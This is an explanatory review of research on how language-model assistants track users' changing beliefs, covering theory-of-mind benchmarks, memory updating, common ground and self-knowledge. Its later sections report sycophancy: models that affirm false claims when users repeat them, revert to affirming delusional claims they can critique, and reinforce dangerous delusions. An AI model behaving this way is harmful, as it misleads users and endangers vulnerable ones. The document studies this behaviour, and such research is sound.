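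Each case had three questions. One asked directly whether the old fact still held. Another assumed it did, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, with 55.2% across all questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

On the direct question, Gemini was right 92% of the time when both remarks concerned the same thing, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. It was right 69% of the time when a change in one thing affected another, as with the broken leg. When the question presupposed the old fact, these scores fell to 30% and 14% respectively. So at least one model from early 2026 could detect most implied changes if asked about them, but the user's wording could still lead it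 back to the old fact. This is a problem for assistants because users often phrase requests in terms of their old plans.

Some cases are less clear than the broken leg. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. According to Chao and colleagues, the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday, so an assistant would take a large risk if it changed their home address without asking first.

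Assistants that save notes about a user can also fail to update them. Chao and colleagues tested LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, and found that it retrieved the corresponding old note in 60.5% of cases when a new remark arrived, but judged that only 3.3% of those retrieved notes needed updating. In most cases, both notes stayed in memory as if both were current. *Supersede* (2026) likewise attributes agents' failures to difficulty maintaining updates in a limited memory rather than reading them, and found that neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap.

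A stronger model doesn't solve the problem if the relevant remark is missing from its input. When Sun and He tested Claude Sonnet 5 on excerpts from the STALE histories, it scored 39.5% overall. The excerpts contained both the old remark and the new one in only 58% of cases, because a remark that implies a change often shares no words with the fact it changes. A search for Maya's job preferences, for example, might miss a message about her father.

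An assistant that looks for change everywhere makes the opposite error and treats passing requests as lasting preferences. Sun and He found that an automatic checker meant to catch stale values also flagged 36.7% of ordinary questions about past conversations. Some of those questions may have involved real changes, so the false alarm rate is probably lower.

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles, where the right conclusion at each step is certain, to measure how often models fail to revise a conclusion when they should and how often they abandon one they should keep. The puzzles tested the model's own conclusions from the evidence, not its ability to track a user's beliefs. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each puzzle three times. It failed at least once to revise its conclusion in 60% of the rule-finding puzzles that called for a revision, and failed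 at least once to keep a correct conclusion in 47% of those where nothing relevant had changed. Making a model quicker to update would therefore not be enough to fix both errors, at least for small models like this one.

### Requirements that arrive a piece at a time

Sometimes the user's wishes stay the same and only the assistant's understanding of them has to change. Maya might begin with "Write my resignation letter" and add later that she wants to leave on 1 June, that the letter should be short, and that Tom mustn't think she decided before the bonus. If the assistant writes a full draft after the first message, it has to invent a leaving date and a reason. When Maya supplies the real details, it may edit that draft but leave in some of the outdated details it invented.

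Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 instructions for tasks such as coding, maths and writing summaries. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. For example, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user reveals only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes as they melt.

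Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was given in pieces over several turns than when it was given all at once. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when all the pieces were listed in a single message, so splitting up the instruction had not made it unclear. Their best attempts got only 16% worse, but they became much less dependable, with the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubling.

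Laban and colleagues trace this mainly to models answering too early. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, then relied too much on their earlier attempts when the user gave the real details. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between, much as GPT-4o did with the scenes in DynToM. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

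Reminding the model of what the user had said only partly made up for splitting the instruction across messages. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it got the full instruction at once and 59.1% when it got the instruction in pieces. Its score rose to 65.3% if the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, and to 76.6% if the user summarized them once at the end, though a real assistant wouldn't know which message would be the last. In both cases the model's own early attempts stayed in the conversation, which may be why even a complete restatement didn't bring its score back to 93.0%.

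The simulated users always supplied everything the task required in the end. Real users may leave things out or change their minds on the way, so the researchers expect real conversations to go worse. The simulated users also gave out information in smaller pieces than most people do, but a follow-up with two GPT-4o models found the same problem when the instruction came in just two parts.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later work suggests that much of the problem comes from answering too soon. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait for the details before answering, which raised its accuracy on piecemeal instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. A user whose assistant still answers too soon can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation and putting everything in the first message. Maya would put her leaving date, the length she wants and her worry about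 Tom in one request, with no old draft for the assistant to revise.

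## Beliefs about other people's beliefs

When Maya asks for a letter that won't make Tom think she decided before the bonus, the assistant has to reason about one person's view of another person's mind. "Maya thinks Tom thinks she leaves in June" is a second-order belief, as in the ice cream van story, and each further layer adds one order. Researchers have usually judged the difficulty of such questions by counting the layers in the wording. This can be misleading because people who learn something together usually hold the same belief and know that they share it.

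You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, illustrate this with a four-layer question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. But if all four people watched the cake's last move and knew that the others were watching, the answer is just where the cake ended up.

### Counting events instead of layers

You et al. count the events a reader has to tell apart to answer a question, and call this number the question's effective order. Suppose Maya has resigned. On day 1, HR tells her and Tom together that she leaves on 1 June. On day 5, HR tells Maya alone that the date is now 1 July. When does Maya think Tom believes she will leave?

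The question names a chain of people, Maya and then Tom. A prefix is the chain cut off after one or more people, so this chain has two prefixes, "Maya" and "Maya, Tom". The effective order comes from three steps:

1. For "Maya", find the latest event that settles what she believes. This is day 5, when she heard about 1 July.
2. For "Maya, Tom", find the latest event that settles what she thinks he believes. She has no reason to think he heard the news on day 5, so this is day 1.
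3. Count the distinct events. There are two, so the effective order is 2.

The event for the full chain gives the answer, which is 1 June. In symbols, the effective order of a question about k people is

r = |{s₁, …, s_k}| ≤ k

where s_j is the latest event that settles the belief for the first j people, and the vertical bars mean "the number of different items in". A question has full effective order when r = k, so that every layer depends on an event of its own.

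What happened on day 5 can change both the effective order and the answer:

| Day 5 | Event for "Maya" | Event for "Maya, Tom" | Effective order | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya alone hears about 1 July | Day 5 | Day 1 | 2 | 1 June |
| Maya and Tom hear together | Day 5 | Day 5 | 1 | 1 July |
| Maya hears, and Tom secretly overhears | Day 5 | Day 1 | 2 | 1 June |

The overhearing case matters because full effective order doesn't rule out every shortcut. If Maya alone hears the news, Tom still believes the date is 1 June, so a model that ignored Maya and reported Tom's own belief would get the right answer. If Tom overhears, he and Maya both believe the real date, 1 July, and only a model that works out what Maya thinks Tom believes will answer 1 June.

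The overhearing case also shows that a question can have more layers of belief than events that determine them. One example is "What date does Tom think Maya thinks he believes?" The event on day 5 determines both what Tom believes and what he thinks Maya believes. But he knows she didn't notice him, so the event on day 1 determines what he thinks she thinks he believes. The question has three layers and an effective order of 2.

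### What the older tests measured

You and colleagues applied this count to the hardest questions in three existing tests. One of them, *HI-TOM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2023), has questions up to fourth order about stories like Maxi's, in which characters move objects, leave rooms and sometimes tell each other things. The other two, ToMi and ExploreToM, stop at second order. Programs generated the stories in all three tests, so the auditors could take the events from the programs' logs.

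| Test | Layers in the question | Questions audited | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

The 2.5% for Hi-ToM is three questions out of 120. Between its second-order and fourth-order questions, the number of layers doubles but the average effective order rises only from 1.40 to 2.07.

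Just over half of the lost layers in Hi-ToM came from adding a person who had seen the same event as someone already in the chain. Another third came from absences during which nothing relevant happened, as if Tom left the room and nobody mentioned a new date while he was out. In the rest, one statement settled several layers at once. Separately, 85% of the fourth-order answers matched either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real location, so a model could do very well on Hi-ToM's hardest questions by answering easier ones.

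Hi-ToM's answer key also has problems. Every question appears twice, with different instructions, and the two copies have different "correct" answers for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions.

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 each answered all 400 selected Hi-ToM questions correctly when using a method called RecToM, which is unrelated to the film-recommendation benchmark of the same name. The method rewrites the story as a series of states and events, works out what the first person in the chain would have seen, and then works out the second person's view as the first person would understand it. GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% with step-by-step reasoning alone. The method handles these stories, but given the audit, the result is weak evidence about questions that really need four separate perspectives.

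### The claim of adult performance

The best-known claim about higher orders comes from Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven short stories about everyday social situations and a set of true-or-false statements about each. Half of the statements tested memory for facts, and the other half tested understanding of mental states, including feelings and wishes, at orders two to six. GPT-4 judged 89% of the mental-state statements correctly, compared with 90% for people and 84% for Flan-PaLM, an older Google model. On sixth-order statements, GPT-4 scored 93% and people scored 82%.

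Street and colleagues count the reader's own mental state as the first order, so their sixth order has at most five layers by the usual count, which this report has used so far. The audit by You and colleagues found only three or four, because some of the mental states were side by side in the sentence rather than nested. The sixth-order statements had an average effective order of 2.00, and no statement at any level had an effective order above three. For almost half of the true statements with three or more layers, the story stated the nested mental state outright. This part of the audit is less certain than the rest, because the stories had no event logs and a language model had to identify the events.

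The 90% human score is the accuracy of a majority vote, so a typical adult working alone might do much worse. Each of the 29,259 participants judged one statement, and the researchers took the majority's answer for each statement as the human answer. If 60% of people judged a statement correctly, it counted as fully correct.

GPT-4's lead at sixth order comes from 14 statements, each presented in four ways. GPT-4 was right in 52 of the 56 trials and people in 46, a difference that is not statistically significant. Street and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at sixth order. In the 2024 preprint, they wrote that the best models had "developed a generalised capacity for ToM" (theory of mind). They left this claim out of the published abstract and added in the discussion that the results may not carry over to dialogue. GPT-4 did match adults on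 this test, which was impressive for its time, but the test can't show that either GPT-4 or the adults kept more than two or three perspectives distinct.

### How many layers people manage

Psychologists disagree about how many layers of nested mental states people can follow, for much the same reason. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (2015), O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues showed 66 students four filmed stories and then pairs of short videos. Only one video in each pair fitted the story. The students chose correctly about 90% of the time, with no clear decline up to seven layers, though they became less confident as the layers increased.

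Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, thought such results too good to be true. The number of possible mental states grows very quickly with depth. With A people, L possible locations for an object and R layers, they put it at

AL × (AL − L)^(R − 1)

Two people and two locations give 4 possibilities at one layer and 64 at five. Adding a third person raises these to 6 and 1,536.

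Wilson and colleagues found that people could often answer the questions without following most of the layers. One earlier test had a true-or-false statement with nine layers. They shortened it in all 16 possible ways, cutting from either end, and 14 of the shortened versions had the same answer as the original. They also found problems in the questions of O'Grady and colleagues, who had tried to prevent shortcuts by making the two options differ only in the outermost layer.

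So Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which most shortcuts led to a different wrong answer. At five layers, people chose correctly 80% of the time on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, where guessing among the seven options would give 14%. They could reread the story while answering. In a second study, one group was offered £10 for a perfect score, told to take its time and led up to the hard question one layer at a time. This group reached 45%, compared with 15% for a group without this help. Even with help, most participants got both stories right only at one and two layers.

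The new stories were probably also harder in other ways, since they had five characters and many changes of location. Adults did worse on the two-layer questions than expected, given that many six-year-olds pass simpler ones. The 17% may therefore underestimate what people can do in a simpler setting, but the old tests clearly overestimated people's ability. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* found a drop with even fewer layers, as teenagers and young adults found second-order false beliefs significantly easier than third-order ones.

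### HopToM

For language models, You and colleagues built a test called HopToM on the same principle. Before writing any story, they decided who would learn what and who would know about it. This let them check in advance that every layer of a question depended on a different event. The stories include secret observation, lies, honest mistakes, people who are present but not paying attention, and people who find out only later what someone else knew.

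There are 100 of these situations, each written once as a story and once as a dialogue between several people. Each version comes with five certified questions, one at each order from first to fifth and all with full effective order. It also has four control questions, most of them with layers that collapse into fewer events. Models had to answer in their own words. These are the results for the 1,000 certified questions when models answered directly, alongside a small study of people:

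| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of four models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 58.3% |
| Second | 62.0% | 33.0% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Third | 58.5% | 42.5% | 43.6% | 58.3% |
| Fourth | 32.5% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Fifth | 36.0% | 21.5% | 21.9% | 11.7% |

The other two models in the average are Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The fall from 73.5% to 20.0% was uneven across depths. Third-order questions were about as hard as second-order ones, and Opus did better on the third-order questions. Most models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth, or equally well. You et al. suggest that scores rose at fifth order because each deeper layer in their certified questions depends on an earlier event, so a model that simply names a place from the start of the story has a fair chance of being right about the deepest layer.

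The low scores may not be a fixed limit. When You and colleagues turned on extended thinking in the same study, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, average accuracy at fourth order rose from 20.0% to 60.5%. The higher figure covers fourth-order questions from the full test, so it is comparable with the figure in the table only if both cover the same questions. An assistant that reasons before it replies should do much better than the table suggests.

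The form of the answer mattered even more for Opus, whose score on the questions about the stories rose from 34.0% to 92.4% when it had seven options to choose from. GPT-6 Sol barely changed, from 55.4% to 58.3%, and DeepSeek got worse. The wrong options could include the object's real location and the answers to shorter questions, so a model couldn't easily pass by dismissing absurd choices. Opus could probably follow these beliefs to some extent without the list. Perhaps the list prompted it to compare possibilities it would otherwise not have considered.

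The human figures come from 20 people, recruited through a Chinese online survey panel, who answered questions about three of the stories from memory. Each order had 60 answers, so the 6.7% at fourth order is four correct answers. The models had the full text available when they answered, so the study doesn't show that they are better than people at reasoning about nested beliefs. Memory probably explains much of the result, since the adults got fewer than a third of the second-order questions right.

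Comparing these results with the control questions is more informative because the same people answered both kinds. At second order, they got 76.7% of the controls and 31.7% of the certified questions right. At fourth order, they got 41.7% and 6.7% right. Questions with the same number of layers in their wording were much easier when they depended on fewer events or when a simpler question had the same answer. The participants didn't seem to notice how badly they were doing, since their average confidence was 3.8 out of 5.

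### Answering a shallower question

When models get a nested question wrong, they often give the right answer to a shorter one. A study by You and colleagues examined this in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, whose internal workings the researchers could change. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct for a chain that stopped earlier. At second order, most errors gave the last person's own belief. For example, when asked what Maya thinks Tom believes, a model would answer with what Tom himself believes.

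Matching answers could be a coincidence, so the researchers tested which part of the story each answer depended on. They prevented the model from using one paragraph while it processed the question and answered, then measured how much less likely the original answer became. When the model was right, hiding the paragraph with the event for the full chain made its answer at least 100,000 times less likely on average. Hiding the paragraphs for shorter chains had little effect.

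The pattern reversed when the model had given the answer to a shorter question. Hiding the paragraph for the shorter chain had the largest effect in 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, and hiding the paragraph for the full chain had little effect. So the text contained the evidence the model needed, but the model relied on evidence for another question.

Many of the young children in the study by Arslan and colleagues also stopped one layer short, though they may not have gone wrong for the same reason as the models. The finding about models covers only two fairly small ones without extended thinking, and nobody has shown that larger ones, such as GPT-6 Sol, fail in this way.

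### HopTrace

If models tend to stop partway along the chain, one solution is to give that part of the job to an ordinary program. HopTrace, which You and colleagues propose alongside the test, does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads the story once and writes a list of records in time order. Each record says what information someone received, who had access to it, who knew about whose access, and whose own belief changed.
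2. For a question, the program splits the chain of people into its prefixes.
3. For each prefix, it searches the whole list from the latest record backwards until it finds one that settles that belief.
4. It answers with the information in the record for the full chain, and lists the records it used so that a person can check them.

For the overhearing case, the first record would show that Maya and Tom learned "1 June" together. The second would show that both learned "1 July", and that Tom knew Maya had learned it but she didn't know that he had. To find what Maya thinks Tom believes, the program starts with the second record. Because Maya didn't know Tom had learned "1 July", the program goes back to the first record and returns "1 June".

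Each search needs to start again from the end of the story. A simpler program might find the last time Maya's belief changed, on day 5, and then look for Tom's latest belief up to that point. It would answer "1 July", because Tom had overheard by then. Replacing the separate searches with this kind of lookup lowered HopTrace's accuracy by 39.9 points, more than any other change the researchers tried. Removing the information about who knew of whose access lowered it by 23.5 points.

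The next table compares HopTrace with three other ways of answering the certified questions about the stories, with results averaged over the four models. TimeToM, like RecToM, has the model work through the story in several steps from the characters' points of view.

| Order | Step-by-step reasoning | TimeToM | RecToM | HopTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.3% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Second | 62.0% | 67.5% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
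| Third | 49.8% | 45.8% | 49.0% | 72.8% |
| Fourth | 39.3% | 48.3% | 45.0% | 70.3% |
| Fifth | 34.8% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 81.0% |

HopTrace is far better than TimeToM on questions of third order and above, but no better on second-order questions, which are the ones an assistant is most likely to need. With GPT-6 Sol, HopTrace scored 70% on second-order questions, clearly worse than TimeToM's 83%.

RecToM averaged 54.9% over all five orders, far below its perfect score on Hi-ToM. The new questions are harder, but some of the drop may come from how You and colleagues ran the method. They adapted its instructions, and their version averaged only 72.0% on Hi-ToM.

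With extended thinking on, HopTrace raised accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2% on fourth-order questions and from 57.9% to 85.8% on fifth-order questions. Because one reading of a story serves every question about it, HopTrace used about 4,200 tokens per story, compared with about 86,000 for TimeToM and 165,000 for RecToM.

The quality of the records limits the program's accuracy. On a sample of 90 questions, HopTrace scored 73.1% with records written by models and 100% with correct records. Qwen3-32B often left out who knew about whose access, and HopTrace raised its score on the whole test only from 25.3% to 38.7%, while Gemma's score rose from 33.2% to 67.7%.

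HopTrace also simplifies beliefs by treating each one as a definite value, such as a date or a place, that lasts until an event changes it. It can't record that Tom half suspects something, that Maya doesn't quite trust what personnel told her, or that Tom might work out the new date from a meeting in her calendar. The story must also say who was present at each event, and someone has to phrase the question as a chain, which Maya won't do when she asks for an email to Tom.

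### How deep an assistant needs to go

Fourth-order questions make a good stress test, but it is difficult to think of a normal request that requires one. Most of what Maya might ask for needs one or two layers:

| Task | Mental state the assistant has to consider | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct her mistake about the notice period | What Maya believes | First |
| Email Tom about her new leaving date | What Maya thinks Tom believes | Second |
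| Avoid suggesting that she decided before the bonus | What Tom will think she had decided | Second, counting a decision as a mental state |
| Keep Tom from noticing that she chose her words to influence him | What Tom thinks she wants him to believe | Third |

Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people usually reason one or two steps deep in games of strategy. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who continued reasoning about each other's choices indefinitely would end up at zero, but most first-time players choose between 20 and 35, which fits about two steps of "they will think that I will think".

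*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) limits its AI agents to second order for this reason. It argues that an agent coordinates better when it adapts to how deeply its partner reasons than when it only reacts to what the partner does. This might also apply to the resignation letter. If Tom would read it as an ordinary resignation, an assistant that imagines him analysing every phrase for hidden motives could write a letter so guarded that it makes him suspicious.

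Some tasks, such as mediation or negotiation, may need third-order reasoning, and Liang and Nakamura included some third-order states in their group conversations because relations within a group can depend on them. But if second order covers most requests, the most worrying result in HopToM is the 44.6% average accuracy at second order, rather than the 20.0% at fourth order. Step-by-step reasoning raised the second-order average on the stories to only 62.0%.

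Everyday questions may rarely have full effective order. Colleagues hear most news together or soon pass it on, so what Maya thinks Tom believes is usually what everyone believes, and an assistant that takes a shortcut would usually be right. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people, too, may avoid nested reasoning much of the time, but add that this is a poor strategy when someone needs the nested answer. The same seems true of assistants, because the shortcut fails when one person knows something that another doesn't, and users are especially likely to want help with wording in those cases, as Maya did when she asked for the letter to Tom.

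How often assistants make such errors with real users is unknown. HopToM consists of stories and conversations among several people, not of users talking to an assistant. None of the beliefs in it are about the model itself, though a user's beliefs about the assistant also matter. Its texts also describe every relevant event, whereas Maya's assistant may not know whether Tom was there on day 5.

The assistant can ask her, though. If she wants an email to Tom about her handover, it could first ask, "Does Tom know that the date has moved to 1 July?" Her answer gives the second-order belief, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it from events. If Tom had secretly overheard, she would say no and be wrong about him, and the assistant couldn't find out. But an email that clearly states the new date would still do what she needs.

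## How user and assistant shape each other's beliefs

Maya has beliefs about the assistant as well as about Tom. She thinks it remembers her contract, knows something about employment rules and is trying to help her. The assistant has to infer these beliefs too, and any of them could be false. Its replies also change the beliefs it is trying to track. If a draft repeats her three-month figure and she mentions the figure again the next day, the assistant may take that as confirmation.

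### Common ground

Common ground is what both parties to a conversation treat as shared and expect each other to treat as shared. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, something is common ground if both people accept it for the purposes of the conversation, both believe that both accept it, both believe that both believe this, and so on. Maya relies on common ground when she writes "the letter" or "the date we had at first", because she expects the assistant to know which letter or date she means.

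People in conversation make sure they understand each other without checking an endless series of beliefs. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described this process in 1991 and called it grounding. One person says something, the other shows they have understood with a nod, an "uh-huh" or just a sensible next remark, and they move on once the understanding seems good enough for their purposes.

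This works badly with a language model, which can produce a sensible reply even when it lacks the information it needs. Suppose Maya starts a new conversation in week three and the saved notes don't include the notice clause. She asks for a letter, and the model writes a polished one without asking about the contract. If a colleague had written it, she could reasonably assume he had looked at the contract, because otherwise he would have asked for it. She can also still see the contract in her old chats, so it seems shared even though the model no longer has it.

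Her belief that the assistant has the contract is a second-order belief. It is false because she saw the contract go in but had no sign that it was no longer there. The opposite can also happen. The saved notes may mention her father's illness when she has forgotten telling the assistant about it, and she may find it unsettling when the subject comes up.

The assistant could fix the problem with one sentence: "I don't have your contract in this conversation, so could you paste the notice clause?" To write this, it has to infer that the user thinks it has the contract, and notice that it doesn't.

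### A learner that models what its teacher thinks it knows

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a program that tracks what a person believes about it. The program, which isn't a language model, learns a rule for sorting cards that differ in colour, fill, number and shape. For example, red cards might go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, while green cards can go in either. A human teacher places one card at a time, the program comments on what it has learned, and the teacher stops when the program seems to have learned the rule.

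Teachers can misjudge what such a learner knows. They may keep placing typical red and blue cards, which feel like good examples, and neglect the cards that would show that shape doesn't matter. They may also expect comments that confirm the rule they have in mind. The program kept several models of its teacher, with and without these habits, and gave more weight to the ones that better predicted the teacher's next card. It used these models to estimate what the teacher thought it knew, and told the teacher when this differed enough from what it actually knew. For example, it might say that the teacher seemed to want it to know that the rule was about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

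Thirty people each taught this learner and two simpler learners that had no model of the teacher. To make the comparison fair, the simpler learners could also make two statements at once, both about their own uncertainty. One did so whenever the full learner would have detected a mismatch, and the other did so at random. After two-statement comments, people chose more informative cards when teaching the full learner than when teaching either simpler one. They also rated the full learner's comments as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for both simpler learners.

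The benefits were otherwise modest. People didn't finish faster or feel more confident that the learner understood them, and many couldn't tell the three apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that people taught the full program better without realising it. The task was also unusually favourable. Unlike a language model, the program stored a probability for every possible rule, so it could always calculate exactly how uncertain it was.

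### Who treats whom as having a mind

Researchers use the term mutual theory of mind for a conversation in which the person and the AI each form a view of the other's mind and revise it in response to the other's replies. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, measured this by labelling each message for whose mind it refers to:

- the user's own mind ("I'm feeling optimistic!")
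- the assistant's own mind ("I think that's smart")
- the assistant's mind, when the user is speaking ("What do you think?")
- the user's mind, when the assistant is speaking ("It sounds like you have a great plan already")

They ran 23,400 conversations with language models playing both parts. Each simulated user was an ordinary person, usually with one added trait, such as extraversion or low knowledge of AI. The assistant was neutral, sycophantic or "prosocial", meaning it encouraged the user's independence. In half of the set-ups, it also had five facts about the user, described as coming from earlier sessions. The simulated user didn't know the assistant had them.

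In this memory condition, the user made the opposite mistake to Maya's and underestimated what the assistant knew. When GPT-6.1 Sol played the user, it asked in 9.4% of its messages how the assistant knew a personal detail. Memory also increased the share of its messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, by 9.2 percentage points. Memory made no difference to that share when a model trained specifically to imitate people played the user.

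Nine of the 13 user characteristics made simulated users more likely to treat the assistant as having a mind. Attachment anxiety had the largest effect, at 13.4 points. Telling the assistant to be sycophantic increased its references to its own mind by 15.2 points and to the user's mind by 11.1 points. It changed the simulated users' references to the assistant's mind by only 1.0 point.

Flattery may still affect how people see an assistant. Yan and colleagues cite another study in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to real people than to simulated users. Their own results also depended heavily on which model played the user. Attachment anxiety had an effect of 24.0 points with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.6 with GPT-6.1 Sol. And someone can ask "What do you think?" without believing that a program thinks. The study provides a way to measure such references to an assistant's mind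 and some hypotheses to test on people. It provides little evidence about specific beliefs like Maya's, since a user can be sure that an assistant has no mind and still assume that it has her contract.

### Knowing what one doesn't know

To notice that the contract is missing, an assistant needs a self-model, a representation of what it knows, what it lacks and what it has already said. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested part of this with a text game. The model is one of four players, in two teams, who watch objects go into containers. Players leave and re-enter the room and don't learn what happens while they are out. At the end, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that, the model can pass, or it can give up half a point to ask another player what a container holds or to tell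 another player what it holds.

In the self-knowledge scenarios, the model must answer a question on its team's behalf. If it was in the room until the end, it has the information it needs and should pass. If it left while others stayed, the contents may have changed, so it should ask its teammate. Other scenarios test whether it can recognize that its teammate has outdated information and needs to be told.

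Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act immediately, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at anything. Some newer ones matched people at judging what others knew or believed, but none did notably better than chance on self-knowledge. When they could write a reasoning trace before acting, several recent models also reached human level on self-knowledge. The human baseline came from only ten people, recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment, so it mainly shows that people can play the game.

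There is another possible explanation for the poor self-knowledge scores. Asking costs half a point and a correct answer earns one, so a player who thinks the object probably hasn't moved will score more on average by passing. A model could know that it might be out of date and still decide not to pay. Two further experiments, on models that had done at least partly well when acting immediately, help to separate these explanations:

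| | Self-knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Game with a list of what each player knows | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Plain questions about who knows what, with no points at stake | 61.5% | 95.0% |

Guessing would score about 50% in the game. The models did well when the text told them they lacked the information, so they understood the rules and were willing to give up points to ask. They did poorly on plain questions about their own knowledge, where no points were at stake. This supports Ackerman's view that the models have trouble seeing themselves as a player who can miss things, although two of the six models that answered the plain questions scored above 70%.

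The game tests whether a model can imagine missing events in a fictional room. Noticing that a document is missing from its own input is a related task that may be easier, since the model can search its input for the contract. Many assistants can also reason before replying, so the result is most worrying for quick replies, in which an assistant may infer that Maya thinks it has her contract but fail to notice that it doesn't.

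A self-model is also important for interpreting what Maya says after reading the assistant's drafts. Suppose the assistant doesn't have the contract and considers one month and three months equally likely. If Maya had just read the clause, she might say "three months" 95% of the time if that were correct and 5% of the time if it weren't. Her statement would then raise the probability of three months from 50% to 95%. But if she is only repeating the figure in the assistant's draft, she would say it just as often either way, and the probability should stay at 50%. An assistant that doesn't track which claims came from its own replies would count her repetition of its guess as evidence that the guess was right.

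### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or reinforce their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. It may partly come from training that rewards answers people find agreeable rather than accurate ones (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*).

An assistant can model a user's belief without adopting it, or adopt it without modelling it. It models Maya's belief if it records that she thinks her notice period is three months, and adopts the belief if it writes the letter as though three months were correct. Many models in the KaBLE tests refused to acknowledge a user's false belief because they wouldn't adopt it, while the assistants tested in XYBench often adopted a mistaken method without any sign that they had noticed the belief behind it. A sycophantic assistant could have an excellent user model and use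 it to work out what the user would like to hear.

An experiment on delusions suggests that models can also affirm claims they recognize as bad. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model in conversations with simulated users who made delusional claims. The models affirmed claims that they criticized correctly when shown them alone. They pushed back when told to be honest or told that their replies had made the user more confident, but they returned to affirming the claims within a few turns.

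Luthra's best guess is that a model treats its own earlier agreement as a reason to keep agreeing, but the experiments didn't test this. It would resemble how models in the study by Laban and colleagues relied too much on their own early drafts. Most of the interventions used only Haiku 5.5, and the samples were small.

### Repeating a false claim

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether models would accept false statements after hearing them repeatedly, even though repetition adds no evidence. According to Hedrih, they wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements on the first prompt and 18 on the fiftieth. Sometimes it accepted a statement, rejected it and accepted it again, so the final answer a user got would depend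 on when they stopped repeating the statement.

Each model gave 5,000 replies. GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and the other five models in less than 1.5% each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 0.08%, or four replies. All these models are old, and newer ones may do better still on bare repetition.

The researchers then showed each model its own mistaken replies in a new conversation. Mace Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's account of the work, that four of the models corrected every one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four mistaken replies, though four is too few to draw a firm conclusion. As in Luthra's experiment, models could often reject a claim outside the conversation in which they had accepted it.

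The researchers also argued with the models, using 33 prompts that grew more forceful and ended in insults. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

Low rates of agreement with "All fungi are plants" are only slightly reassuring for Maya. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts and 23.4% of the affirmations, and her notice period is very obscure, since no model's training data is likely to contain it. Without the contract, the assistant cannot check what she says. Users also tend to give reasons and tell stories rather than repeat one sentence fifty times, and a model that rejects a repeated claim might still accept a plausible story.

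### Delusions and selective truths

The most serious cases involve users who are losing touch with reality. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on an analysis of such users' conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the conversations were selected from delusional users, they can't show how common the problem is among all users, or whether these people would have become ill without a chatbot.

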